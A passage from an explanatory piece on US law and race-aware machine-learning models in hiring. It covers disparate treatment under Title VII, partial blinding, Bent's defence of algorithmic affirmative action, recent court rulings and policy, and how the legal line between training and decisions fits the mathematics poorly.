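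But treating people differently because of race, called disparate treatment, is also generally unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or use different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Separate thresholds for each race are therefore very risky in hiring. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, American programmers tend to leave race out of a model's inputs to comply with the law.

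The law is less settled on whether race may shape the training data. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) argues for a middle course it calls partial blinding, in which the developer uses race in training but the finished model does not take it as an input. It considers this compatible with Title VII. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) asks whether an employer may use race in an algorithm to counteract a disparity that a race-blind one would produce. Bent warns that it is unclear how courts will answer, but he defends such algorithms under the Supreme Court's affirmative action doctrine.

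Defences like Bent's assume that race-aware methods are discrimination that the doctrine must justify. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that a court should first ask whether a given method discriminates at all, because not every race-conscious effort to reduce bias triggers special scrutiny. According to a summary by Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance tools, the article concludes that correcting a dataset's limitations is generally permissible. The article's argument has mattered more since 2023, when the Supreme Court weakened the affirmative action defence by ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

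In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order did not repeal Title VII, and legal scholars still treat the doctrine as in effect. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that bias is easier to measure in an algorithm than in a human decision-maker, because anyone with access can rerun the algorithm under controlled conditions.

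The legal distinction between training and decisions does not match the mathematics well. A model that has race as an input and learns from balanced data can make exactly the same decisions as one with a separate threshold for each race, and the Californian models nearly did. A court could treat the two very differently, or could decide that the first is effectively the same as the second. Removing race from the finished model avoids that problem, but the model then has to infer group from other columns, which can be unfair to individuals, as in the hiring example by Lipton and colleagues.
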